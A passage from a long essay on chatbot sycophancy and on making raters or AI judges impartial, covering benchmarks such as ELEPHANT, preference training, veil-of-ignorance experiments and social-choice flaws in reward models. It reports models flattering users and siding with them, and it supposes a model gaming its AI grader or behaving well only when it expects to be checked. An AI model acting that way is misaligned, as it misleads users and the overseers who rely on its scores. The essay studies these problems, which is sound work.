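Few of these tasks resemble a quarrel with a brother, so the result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that a chatbot can lean towards its user and still improve the user's decision. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that users liked an even more sycophantic version less. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) likewise found that trust rose and then fell as answers became more validating. Users seem to prefer a chatbot that sides with them moderately, so their approval gives developers no reason to supply unlimited flattery.

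### Asking from both sides

If a model sides with Maya because it thinks she is right, it should side against Tom when he asks. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for this kind of sycophancy, using 1,591 Reddit disputes in which voters had found the author not at fault. They had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side, then asked 11 models for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models found both tellers not at fault in 48 per cent of the pairs. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5, 40 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

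This comparison depends much less on whether Reddit is right, since a judge with any settled view of who was to blame should find one side at fault. But the models could not answer that nobody was at fault, so a model that reached that judgement would have to clear both narrators. GPT-4o's retelling may also have left out or softened what had made the other person look bad. A model that treated both stories as true could then clear both narrators without favouring either.

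The same team rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the model was no longer judging its user. On the posts where voters had blamed the author, GPT-4o had offered emotional validation 76 percentage points more often than human commenters did, and the rewrite reduced this gap to 32 points. Its verdicts changed far less. The share of pairs in which it cleared both sides fell from 40 to 35 per cent, while Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 67 to 68 per cent. Both models also accepted the blamed authors' framing slightly more often. Much of the comfort evidently depended on the user being the person in the story, whereas the verdicts seem to come largely from believing whoever tells it.

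Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found a larger change in verdicts. They asked seven models to evaluate the narrator of each of 200 Reddit posts, then sent the same posts as if the user had written them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7 per cent of its critical verdicts when it replied to the user, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped 46.3 per cent. Changes in the other direction were rare. But only the first prompt explicitly asked for an evaluation, so some models may have left out a verdict because the second prompt didn't ask for one.

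Li and colleagues also told the models how the user had been feeling. This made most of them more sycophantic, and the effect was largest for negative states, particularly loneliness and distress. Sycophancy rose by 17 to 25 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Often the model stopped giving a verdict rather than openly taking the user's side.

### When support is appropriate

A gentler answer isn't always a worse one, since a lonely user may need comfort more than a verdict. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition that allows for this. It counts an answer as sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model moves towards it, and the answer becomes less accurate, less independent or less willing to correct the user as a result. For the last condition, the test is whether a knowledgeable,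 honest adviser would have said something materially different.

On this test, a model may tell Maya that it's natural to feel angry about the last holiday. It should not tell her that Tom has nothing to complain about, because an honest adviser would first want to know what she had promised him. Many of the scores above don't distinguish between comforting a user and taking their side. ELEPHANT counts an answer as validating if it comforts the user, even if it also tells the user to apologise. The figures for comfort therefore overstate the harm to absent people, and the verdicts on both sides of a quarrel are better evidence of that harm.

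### Does the preference come from ratings?

Raters' choices reward some of this behaviour. The ELEPHANT paper compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice in three preference datasets. It found emotional validation in 38 per cent of the preferred answers and 33 per cent of the rejected ones. Indirect advice was also slightly more common in preferred answers (58 per cent against 54), but accepting the user's framing was not. These differences are small, and preferred answers may have been better in other ways too.

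In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for such a bias and found that both people and the models trained on people's preferences often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer, according to the summary in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026).

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release. The company believed that several changes, including the use of these clicks, had together weakened the main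 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. We therefore can't tell from this episode how much the clicks contributed.

Yang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against blaming ratings. They tested three small open models after each stage of training. On ELEPHANT's measures, OLMo 3's average score rose from 53 per cent after pretraining to 84 per cent after training on examples of good answers. Preference training then added only four points, and it slightly lowered the scores of the other two models, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. But many of the example answers came from other models that had already been trained on preferences. Human approval may therefore have shaped the small models indirectly, through the answers they learned to imitate.

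### Where current models stand

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated ELEPHANT's Reddit tests on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These models are recent, though no longer their makers' most advanced. Across all four measures combined, the consumer apps gave sycophantic answers between 57 per cent (Gemini) and 82 per cent (ChatGPT) of the time. Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the interface that developers use. ChatGPT told both sides of a quarrel that they weren't at fault 24 percentage points more often in the app. DeepSeek did so less often in the app, in 43 per cent of pairs compared with 82 per cent outside it. Klem and Peters couldn't identify the cause, but some of the sycophancy users see may come from companies' instructions to be warm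 and supportive, rather than from training.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found much lower rates of sycophancy, 9 per cent in conversations where users asked for guidance and 25 per cent in those about relationships. Often Claude had agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. These figures come from real conversations, in which many users had done nothing wrong, and the classifier counted only excessive agreement or praise. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems, and another copy of Claude graded the answers. Opus 4.7's rate on relationship questions was half that of Opus 4.6, although other changes in training may have helped.

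A later comparison suggests a further small improvement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 and Opus 5 an average of 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The audit measures unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology, so a model could score well and still accept Maya's account of Tom.

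### Sympathy or the pursuit of approval?

Li and colleagues found that many models are most lenient when the user is suffering, as we would expect if they had mainly learned raters' sympathy for the user. If models had mainly learned to win approval, we would expect them to give way when the user objects, and Anthropic found sycophancy in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9 per cent of the others.

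Approval probably explains more than sympathy does. Sympathy for Maya as a person would not lead a model to clear Tom as soon as he asked, but a habit of pleasing whoever is asking would. People also reward this habit outside experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, and found that those beliefs were most often about what an absent person thought or felt. The risk usually came from Claude validating what the user already believed. The Decoder reports that users at first rated such conversations favourably.

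Misplaced sympathy probably adds to the bias when a user is lonely or distressed. Some of the remaining bias may be credulity, since models cleared both sides nearly as often when the story was about someone else. No study has measured the effects of approval, sympathy and credulity separately. But if approval is the main cause, choosing raters who are fairer to strangers would do little for Tom as long as developers also train on Maya's thumbs-up.

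## Can raters or models be made to judge as an impartial spectator?

Developers could ignore Maya's thumbs-up and ask someone with no stake in her family's holiday to judge the answer. In economics experiments, third parties like this judge more fairly than the people involved, but they can still favour those whose position resembles their own. To get better judgments than these, developers can change what raters see or have a model judge instead.

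### Judges with nothing to gain

Konow (2009), in *Adam Smith and Moral Knowledge*, proposes replacing Smith's imagined spectator with real ones. He doubts that we can reliably imagine an impartial judge, because we supply that judge with our own selective memories of what happened. In one of his earlier experiments, self-deception of this kind accounted for almost two thirds of the unfairness in how people divided money.

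In that experiment, some people divided a sum between themselves and an anonymous partner, while others were paid a fixed fee to divide a sum between two strangers. The people with a stake kept more for themselves than the third parties gave to someone in the same position. In a later study, Konow described several situations and asked people what would be fair in each. Those with opposing interests leaned in opposite directions, and the third parties' average answer fell between them, where an unbiased answer should fall if both sides exaggerate.

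Third parties also agree with one another more than people with a stake do, including about merit. *Equity versus Equality* (Konow, Saijo and Akai, 2020) compares dividing money equally with dividing it in proportion to what each person contributed. Konow reports that, in this work, third parties in both the United States and Japan kept close to proportional shares. People with a stake, when they weren't favouring themselves, more often split the money equally, especially if they knew each other. Konow suggests that the third parties were applying a general principle, while the others were also following a norm of personal relationships.

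That agreement doesn't help with the $5,000, because none of the children has earned treatment. It could also reflect a shared prejudice. Konow considers the objection that his method puts morality to a vote, and that some societies would have voted for slavery. He replies that people sometimes accept practices they don't believe are right, and that slavery works as a counterexample only because we share the intuition that it is wrong. This reply depends on his assumption that everyone shares a moral sense. But a survey of uninvolved Athenians might well have found wide agreement that parents could leave a newborn to die.

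### Favouring people in the same position

In *Whose impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010) tested whether having no stake is enough to make people judge impartially. They put students at a German university into groups with three recipients, and arbitrarily gave each recipient a low, medium or high starting amount. Everyone then proposed how to divide another 180 units of money among the recipients. The recipients made their proposals without knowing which starting amount was theirs, as in Rawls's thought experiment.

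Each group also had an outsider, who received the same fee whatever they proposed. Half of the outsiders, whom the paper called "impartial spectators", had a low, medium or high starting amount of their own and knew which it was. The other half, called "ideal observers", always had the same amount. In the journal version, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013) renamed the two groups "involved spectators" and "detached observers". The new names fit better, because the students were not all-knowing, as an ideal observer would be.

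Since nobody had earned a starting amount, the obvious fair result was an equal total for all three recipients. Detached observers proposed equal totals in 68 per cent of their decisions, compared with 57 per cent for the recipients and 54 per cent for the involved spectators. When involved spectators proposed unequal totals, they tended to favour the recipient who shared their position. Compared with detached observers, spectators with a low starting amount gave the low recipient about 20 units more, those with a medium amount gave the medium recipient 18 more, and those with a high amount gave the high recipient 7 more. The evidence is firmest for the low position, and all of it comes from a few dozen outsiders.

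These spectators had nothing to gain, and they shared only an arbitrary starting amount with the recipient they favoured. Aguiar and colleagues had expected sympathy to work this way, though they didn't measure anyone's feelings. A rater shares much more than that with a child from their own country, so hiring raters with no stake would not by itself make their verdicts impartial.

The recipients' proposals had a different weakness, since they partly reflected the recipients' attitudes to risk. Cautious people tended to propose equal totals, while those who liked risk tended to give more to the recipient who already had the most, perhaps hoping to be that person.

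### Deciding without knowing who you are

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested a choice much like the one between Ellie and the children abroad. American participants could give $200 to a charity that would cure one American of blindness or to one that would cure two people in India. As Marketplace (2020) describes the experiment, the researchers asked some participants to first imagine they had a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians. Those participants were more likely to choose the Indian charity. The donation was real, and the paper reports that simply taking other people's perspectives could not explain the effects it found.

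This turns Harsanyi's observer into an exercise. Raters still know that they are American, but they have a reason to set the fact aside. The exercise also makes the numbers hard to ignore. For the $5,000, raters would imagine a 1 in 51 chance of being Ellie and a 50 in 51 chance of being one of the other children. But these odds already assume the answer, because they count every child equally, and someone who thinks neighbours have a special claim has no reason to accept them.

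In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to choosing principles for an AI. In five studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group that harvested trees from four fields, some much richer than others. The other three members were computer players, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant would follow a rule of helping whoever had the poorest fields or of collecting as many trees as possible, mainly by helping those with the richest. Only some participants knew which field they would have when they chose.

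In four of the studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off. In the two largest studies, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high, enough to turn an even split into roughly 70 to 30. They were also more likely to repeat the choice in a new round where the rule would cost them money. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen the rule without knowing their field chose it again, compared with 30 per cent of those who had chosen it knowing their field.

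Two of the smaller studies make the result harder to interpret. In one, participants were told that the other players were bots, and not knowing their field still made them more likely to help the worst-off, even though no real person was worse off. In the other, the rules were labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of being described, and there was no reliable effect. Some participants may have been responding to the word "disadvantaged" as well as to not knowing their field.

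The two experiments also point towards different principles. Huang's participants moved towards the greatest total benefit, while Weidinger's accepted a smaller total to help those with least. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed in the same way about what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. Not knowing removes self-interest, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a larger total against the needs of the worst-off.

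### Asking raters to consider other viewpoints

In *Labeling In Their Shoes*, Kwon, Clark and colleagues (2025) tried to change how raters think when they label text as sexist or not. These raters often disagree with one another and with experts, even when there are many of them. Some received "cognitive empathy priming", a psychological intervention meant to help them consider perspectives beyond their own. Their labels agreed with the experts' consensus 8 to 20 percentage points more than other raters' labels did. Language models trained on the primed raters' labels agreed with the experts roughly 16 per cent better than models trained on ordinary labels.

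So a change in raters' state of mind can carry through to a trained model. But matching experts doesn't guarantee impartiality, since experts can share a blind spot. Kwon and colleagues report that their findings held when they allowed for bias among the experts, which reduces this concern. The bigger difference from impartial judgment is the task itself. Someone who misses the sexism in a joke has probably failed to consider how it sounds to the women it is about, and can correct the mistake by considering that one additional viewpoint.

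Considering an additional viewpoint can make a choice between victims worse, as it did when people in Batson's experiment imagined Sheri's feelings and moved her ahead of children with stronger claims. Cognitive empathy may be less dangerous because it means understanding someone's viewpoint without necessarily sharing their feelings. Still, a rater who spends a minute on Ellie's situation should spend as long on that of one child abroad, and then take the other forty-nine into account.

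### Redesigning the rating task

Developers could use these findings to change who the raters are and what they see, starting by hiding identities. Aguiar and colleagues mention a 2006 French law that required companies with more than 50 employees to accept anonymous CVs, though most companies ignored the law at first. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* links this kind of blinding to Rawls's veil of ignorance. To keep nearness, vividness and similarity from swaying a rater in the $5,000 case, developers could say only that one option treats one child and the other treats fifty, and that each child will otherwise go blind.

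The rater also loses information that could matter, such as whether Ellie is the user's daughter. The developer can put this back by stating how each child is related to the user without naming any place, so the rater still can't tell which child is a fellow citizen. A summary also hides how well each answer is written. Other raters could judge the writing by comparing pairs of full answers that make the same recommendation. But the reward model might learn from those pairs that stories are good and score Ellie's answer higher for having one. It would need enough comparisons of both kinds to learn that a story can improve an answer without improving the case for one child.

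Konow objects to hiding information because a judge may need the same facts that could cause bias. That is a fair concern, but his test for which facts a judge needs is doubtful. According to Aguiar and colleagues, he counts information as morally relevant if it significantly shifts spectators' average judgment. Ellie's drawings would then be relevant just because they moved enough raters. Brandt's test for the ideal observer had the same flaw, and in both cases we need a moral argument about which details ought to count.

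Developers who don't want to hide details can swap them. Suppose, as before, that the programme's answer is better by 0.3 but Ellie's story adds 0.4 to her answer's appeal, so raters prefer her answer by 53 to 47. Other raters see a version in which one of the children abroad has the drawings and Ellie is just "a local child". Quality and vividness now both favour the programme, and only 33 per cent of raters choose Ellie. The log-odds in her favour are about 0.1 in the original version and −0.7 in the swapped one. Their average, −0.3, is the real difference in quality, and half the gap between them, 0.4, is the bias.

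The developer has to give both versions of a comparison the averaged verdict. If the swapped comparisons were only added to the training data, vividness would still help to predict what raters chose, so the reward model would still learn to reward it. The method also assumes that the story sways raters as much when it is about a child abroad, which may not be true if raters respond more strongly to stories about children similar to themselves. And it removes the influence of whatever the developer swaps, whether or not that influence is justified. Swapping the children's addresses would cancel favouritism towards the rater's own country, but also any special claim that Ellie has as the user's neighbour.

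Showing both options side by side, as developers who collect comparisons already do, should help raters notice how many children each would treat. But raters may then give too much weight to whatever is easiest to compare. If the programme treated fifty children for mild infections, raters might still think that helping fifty rather than one settled the choice.

For that reason, the task should state how much each child stands to lose as well as how many children there are. Statistics made donors less generous to Rokia, but this is less of a problem for raters, who choose between answers and give no money. The numbers correct for neglect of scale and make raters less likely to judge need by the story. Promises and family ties can't be expressed in numbers, so the task should also describe the case.

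In Maya's case, the most useful change is to have someone else rate the answer. Konow's results suggest that a third party would be fairer than either Maya or Tom. But the developer would no longer learn what Maya knows best, such as whether she could use the advice and whether it addressed what she had asked. A third party who reads only her account will also miss the promise she left out. Developers could ask Maya whether the answer was clear, and ask the third party whether it was fair to everyone it mentions. They could also show some third parties the quarrel as Tom would describe it, or ask raters to choose between the answers as though they had an even chance of being Maya or Tom.

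The raters' instructions would also have to change, because telling a third party to pick the answer more helpful to the user would bring back the bias the developer was trying to remove.

### Feedback from written principles

Most of these precautions cost money because they require more raters and more versions of each question. A model can judge thousands of redacted or swapped pairs cheaply, and it has no family or home town to favor. Anthropic's constitutional AI was an early method for using a model as the judge.

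The original method had two stages. In the first, a model answered prompts likely to draw out harmful replies. It then criticised each reply according to a principle drawn at random from a written list, and revised it. Anthropic trained the model on the revised replies. In the second stage, the model produced pairs of replies, and another model compared the replies in each pair using one of the principles. The probability it assigned to each reply being the better one became the label for that pair. Anthropic fitted a reward model to these labels and used it for reinforcement learning, much as in ordinary RLHF.

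Anthropic used the principles only to judge harmlessness. People still compared responses for helpfulness, so raters who thought it helpful to take a user's side could still have influenced the result. Anthropic's current constitution is a long document rather than a short list. Il Foglio's *What if AI didn't want to destroy us* (2026) points out that it relies more on values applied in context than on fixed rules, because no set of rules can anticipate every situation. Smith took the same view of beneficence.

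Using a model as the grader may also reduce partiality towards the user, as it seems to have done for Claude Opus 4.7 on relationship questions.

In the $5,000 case, the principle matters a great deal. A judge told to "prefer the answer that gives every affected person's loss the same weight" should choose the programme, while one told to "prefer the answer a caring friend would give" might well choose Ellie. A vague principle may have little effect, since Raiyan found that telling models to be consistent did not remove their preference for a described child.

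People still have to choose the principles impartially. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested asking which principles people would choose for AI if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or position in society. He expected the answer to differ between kinds of AI, such as a personal assistant and a system that serves the public. He also thought people might want advanced AI to benefit the least well-off most. Weidinger's experiments tested this approach. It is attractive for correcting partial sympathy because a few hundred people could choose a principle carefully, and anyone could read and criticise it, which is impossible with a million separate ratings.

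### Praised or praiseworthy?

Il Foglio's essay compares the training of language models with Smith's account of how we come to imagine an impartial spectator. It concedes that a system trained on recorded approval learns to be praised rather than to be praiseworthy. But Smith's spectator also begins with the desire for praise, and becomes independent only as we absorb other people's judgments and stop needing the people themselves. The essay therefore regards training in which a model evaluates itself against stated principles as a step toward Smith's spectator.

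A judge that gives Maya and Tom equal weight has no reason to please Maya, so its approval is better evidence than hers that an answer is fair to Tom. But the model in training is still rewarded for a high score, and it can get one by exploiting the judge's mistakes. If the judge checks only whether an answer mentions Tom's feelings, the model may learn to add a sentence about Tom and then side with Maya anyway.

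Rewarding a model whenever a judge notices that it has followed a principle also doesn't guarantee that it will acquire anything like Smith's desire to be praiseworthy. It might learn to follow the principle only when there are signs that a judge will check. An essay in Il Foglio makes a related point when it describes machines as having "the judge without the court". They have never felt pain and suffer no consequences for their mistakes, so they have what the essay calls the grammar of morality without its motivation. A model that advises people unsupervised needs that motivation or something that serves the same purpose, but a judge that only compares answers may not, provided that it applies the standard correctly.

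### An outside spectator

Others have proposed that people consult an artificial judge directly. In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described an "artificial moral advisor" based on Firth's ideal observer. Unlike Firth's observer, it would take the user's own principles and values into account, which they argued would support the user's autonomy. But this would also make it less able to correct the user's partiality. If the user sincerely believes that local children come first, an advisor that starts from the user's values may only help the user apply that belief more consistently.

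Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, gives AI a role closer to the one Smith described. The spectator we each imagine can't know more than we do, and each of us experiences only a small range of circumstances. A model trained on the experience of many societies could show us how our conduct might look from places we have never been. Tomczak wants it to complement our judgment where we know we are biased, and leaves us responsible for the decision. One design he suggests is a decision-making AI that consults several internal moral agents, each responsible for one ethical problem.

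Tomczak doesn't think such a tool would be a complete spectator, since real sympathy requires an understanding of emotions that machines lacked. It would add a rather dispassionate layer of assessment. This may be an advantage in the $5,000 case, because the rater already feels plenty for Ellie but knows too little about the others.

### Can anyone check the artificial spectator?

The most obvious objection to using a model is that it learned from the same partial people. Tomczak warns that an AI with no knowledge from outside our society could create a loop in which its suggestions amplify the faults in our judgments. Training on more varied sources would help with biases that differ between societies, such as favouring one's own country. It would help less with a preference for vivid stories, which people in many countries may share. Most of the models in Raiyan's main experiment gave more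 in response to the described child than to statistics, so a developer who replaced raters with one of them might gain nothing.

But bias is often easier to find in a model than in a person. A developer can give the judge both versions of the $5,000 question, with no memory of the first when it sees the second, and repeat the test with thousands of names and places. If the verdict changes with the drawings, the developer can average the verdicts on the two versions or give the judge a redacted summary. The objection is a strong reason to distrust an untested judge, but it is weaker against one that developers test and correct in this way.

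No test can provide the ideal observer's own verdict to compare with the model's. Swapping details tests whether a judge ignores them, so a judge that chose by tossing a coin would pass. It doesn't test whether the judge gives the right weight to the remaining details, such as the number of children or a neighbour's claim. Tomczak wants to be able to question an artificial spectator and hear its reasons, but he similarly thinks that even then we might be unable to tell whether its judgment or our own was better justified.

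Konow's work offers two partial checks on impartiality. First, a fair judge's verdict on a quarrel should usually fall between what Maya and Tom would each say, and a developer can test a model for that. The second check, agreement among judges, is much weaker evidence when the judges are models. Konow's third parties judged separately and had lived different lives, but copies of one model will agree because they are the same model, and different companies' models may agree because they learned from much of the same text.

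There is no answer key for checking human raters either, and we usually don't know which details swayed them. Without an answer key, developers have reason to avoid treating any judge as final, to keep some human third parties, and to look closely at the cases where those people and the model disagree.

### Judging for ourselves

A model that judged well might still do harm if people stopped judging for themselves. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* argues that Smith's spectator works only because we do the imagining. Each time we step outside our own position, we strengthen a habit that guides us later. If we ask a chatbot what to do, the essay says, we get a verdict without the practice.

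The essay also defends the partial feelings that an artificial judge would correct. It argues that we learn compassion and fairness from the people closest to us and only then extend them to strangers, so our attachments are not errors for an algorithm to remove. De Grouchy had a similar view of how sympathy develops. But learning to care by caring about neighbours doesn't show that a neighbour's child should receive money that could save fifty others. In the essay's own account, the spectator extends our attachments to more people, and the question in the $5,000 case is how far to extend them.

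The essay's worry about lost practice is more serious, but the essay supports it with examples, such as drivers who follow a navigation app down dangerous roads, rather than measurements. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot users seem to have learned from the arguments they read, which suggests that advice can also inform people's judgment. Smith thought that the spectator within us often needs a real one to wake it, and that a stranger does this better than a friend. Consulting an outside judge fits his theory as long as we then do some imagining of our own.

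The objection applies more to advice than to training. If a model replaces raters, a fairly small number of people lose practice at judging, but the loss could be much greater if millions of users accept its verdicts about their families and money, even if those verdicts are fair. Cosmos Institute recommends using AI for information and keeping moral conversations for ourselves. A chatbot could follow much of that advice in the $5,000 case. It could tell the user what the money would do for Ellie and for the children abroad, describe one of those children as fully as it describes Ellie, and ask what the user would choose without knowing which child was their own.

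## Can many people's feedback be combined into an impartial verdict?

Better instructions and redacted questions may make each rater fairer, but a developer still has to turn thousands of verdicts into a single score for each response. How to do that depends on why the raters' opinions count.

### What are raters for?

Coyne argues that developers should recruit, instruct and check raters differently depending on whether the raters extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or have authority as representatives of the public.

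OpenAI used raters to extend its own judgment when it trained InstructGPT, an early model built with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned away raters who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Raters can also provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, and for that developers need raters who know the subject. Correcting partial sympathy is easy to justify whether raters are extending a developer's judgment or providing evidence, because in both cases a biased verdict is a mistake.

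Correcting raters' verdicts is contentious when the raters have authority. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature", chosen at random from the population, whose verdicts give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree. A developer who reweights those verdicts because the raters sympathised too much with their neighbours resembles an official who alters a parliament's votes. Some corrections are milder. A judge can tell a jury to ignore the defendant's looks without deciding the verdict for them, and a developer could similarly hide Ellie's drawings from the raters, preferably with their consent.

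Coyne recommends splitting the task so that each question goes to raters in a suitable role. In the $5,000 case, whether the drawings change what Ellie stands to lose is a factual question, and developers can treat a wrong answer as an error. Reasonable people disagree about how much extra a neighbour's child should count, and Coyne would leave that question either to the designers or to representatives. Singer might object that it also has a right answer. Whichever role a company chooses, it should describe that role honestly. Coyne warns that a company that claims to have deferred to the public while keeping control can appear less responsible for the result than it is.

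### One choice, several verdicts

Suppose a chatbot can give one of two responses. Response A would bring one local person 10 units of benefit, and response B would bring ten people in a distant country 3 units each. All eleven people start equally well off. Of the 100 raters, 90 are local and 10 live in the distant country, and each prefers the response that helps their own group.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
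|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters | 90 votes | 10 votes | A |
| Equal weight for the two groups of raters | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| Equal weight for each affected person | 10 units | 30 units | B |
| Priority to the worst off | Second-worst-off person gains 0 | Second-worst-off person gains 3 | B |

Giving priority to the worst off produces a tie, because each response leaves somebody with nothing. The usual tiebreaker is to compare the second worst off person under each response, who gains nothing under A and 3 units under B.

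Ordinary reward modelling would favour the majority's choice. If 90 per cent of raters preferred A, its reward would be about 2.2 points higher than the alternative's. At β = 2, a policy that initially gave each answer half the time would then give A nearly 99 per cent of the time.

The two rules that favor B can also disagree. If B gave each distant person only half a unit, it would produce 5 units in total, so a rule that weighs everyone equally would favor A. Priority to the worst off would still favor B. A poll of the eleven people affected would also favor B, by ten votes to one, because each person gets one vote regardless of how much they stand to gain.

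The first two rules in the table need only votes. The other two require an estimate of how each response would affect each person. Raters could help provide this estimate if developers asked them how much each person would gain, instead of which response they liked.

Hume's standpoint could support either response. On Loeb's reading, the judge sympathises most with the people around the user and less with foreigners. If the user is local, the judge would prefer B only if each distant person counts more than a third as much as the local one. A developer would need to know who belongs to the user's circle, and would still have to choose how much weight to give people outside it.

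Smith's spectator has no ties to anyone, which favours B, but he would want to know what the units stand for rather than simply add them up. Ten units might be a man's sight, and 3 units relief from a mild infection. He would also ask whether the user was related to anyone involved or had promised to help them. A vote of 90 to 10 contains none of this information.

### People who cannot rate

The 100 raters in this example might perfectly represent the chatbot's users, yet ten of the eleven people the choice affects live abroad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors doesn't optimise society's preferences. A representative panel would fix that problem, but if "society" means the users' country, the ten people abroad would still have almost no say.

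Recruiting raters from the groups a response affects would help, partly because they may notice harms that outsiders miss. But different prompts affect different people, so a panel that suits a question about blindness abroad may include nobody who knows about a dispute over a village well.

Animals and people who aren't born yet can't give feedback. When a user asks for the cheapest way to keep hens, or where to bury waste that will leak in a hundred years, the hens and the future residents depend entirely on a rater or designer thinking of them. If developers removed sympathy from the data, they could remove the main reason raters consider these groups. Justice and rights, including animal rights, were already rare in the datasets that Obi and colleagues audited.

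Someone else can speak for these parties, as a guardian speaks for an infant. But guardians aren't a random sample of those they speak for, so Coyne's argument for the authority of a representative panel doesn't apply to them. It makes more sense to treat guardians as sources of evidence. A vet can explain how a crowded cage affects a hen, but the designers would still have to decide how much the hen's suffering counts against a farmer's income.

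### How a reward model settles disagreement

When raters disagree, a standard reward model combines their preferences by a rule that its developers may not know they have chosen. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this rule is the Borda count, which ranks responses by how often each one beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The response with the highest Borda count is the majority's choice when there are only two responses, but may not be when there are more.

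Suppose that only 60 of the 100 raters are local, and that the developers add response C, a badly written version of B. Local raters rank the responses A, B, C, while the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time, but it beats C every time, so its average is 70 per cent. Adding C therefore leads the reward model to score B highest, even though most raters prefer A.

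This does not reliably favor the distant people, because a bad copy of A could have helped A in the same way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies. The developer has to define what counts as a near-copy, and the correction might not change the result here, because every rater thinks C is clearly worse than B. The paper also notes that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many of these pairwise comparisons they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. A wins both of its comparisons, so it would come first.

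Raters who understood the Borda count could also exploit it. If the 60 local raters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win.

Neither rule accounts for how much a response matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students about college and learns from its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by their average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda count produces that ranking when disagreement is only noise that affects every response alike.

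A 50–50 vote can come from indifferent raters or from raters split between two passionate camps. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater can be enough to tell these populations apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on a response's features. Developers could then apply almost any rule to the raters' preferences, including one that favours broad approval over intense disagreement. But they would still know only how strongly the raters felt, which can be poor evidence of how much a response would help anyone.

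### When every rater agrees

A reward model can even score one response above another that every rater prefers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two standards from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it.

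Ge and colleagues proved that fitting a linear reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula can violate both. A linear model gives each feature of a response a weight and adds up the results, and it must use the same weights for every comparison. Suppose all raters prefer an accurate answer to a slightly warmer one that gets the cost of treatment wrong. If warmth decides most of the other comparisons, the weights that best fit the whole dataset may rank the inaccurate answer higher.

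More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. They also show that linear models can satisfy Pareto optimality if developers choose which responses raters compare, but only in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover every combination of features evenly. Ge and colleagues designed a different voting rule that meets both standards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates them less often than the Bradley-Terry method on synthetic and real data.

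These proofs show that failures are possible, but not how often they happen in commercial models. Large groups of raters also rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore suggest treating written principles as the voters. If one answer is more accurate than another and fairer to absent people, a reward model built on those two principles should score it higher.

A reward model that satisfied both standards would reflect its raters' preferences more accurately, but those preferences could still be partial. If every rater chose Ellie because of her drawings, Pareto optimality would require the reward model to choose her too.

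### Protecting the minority

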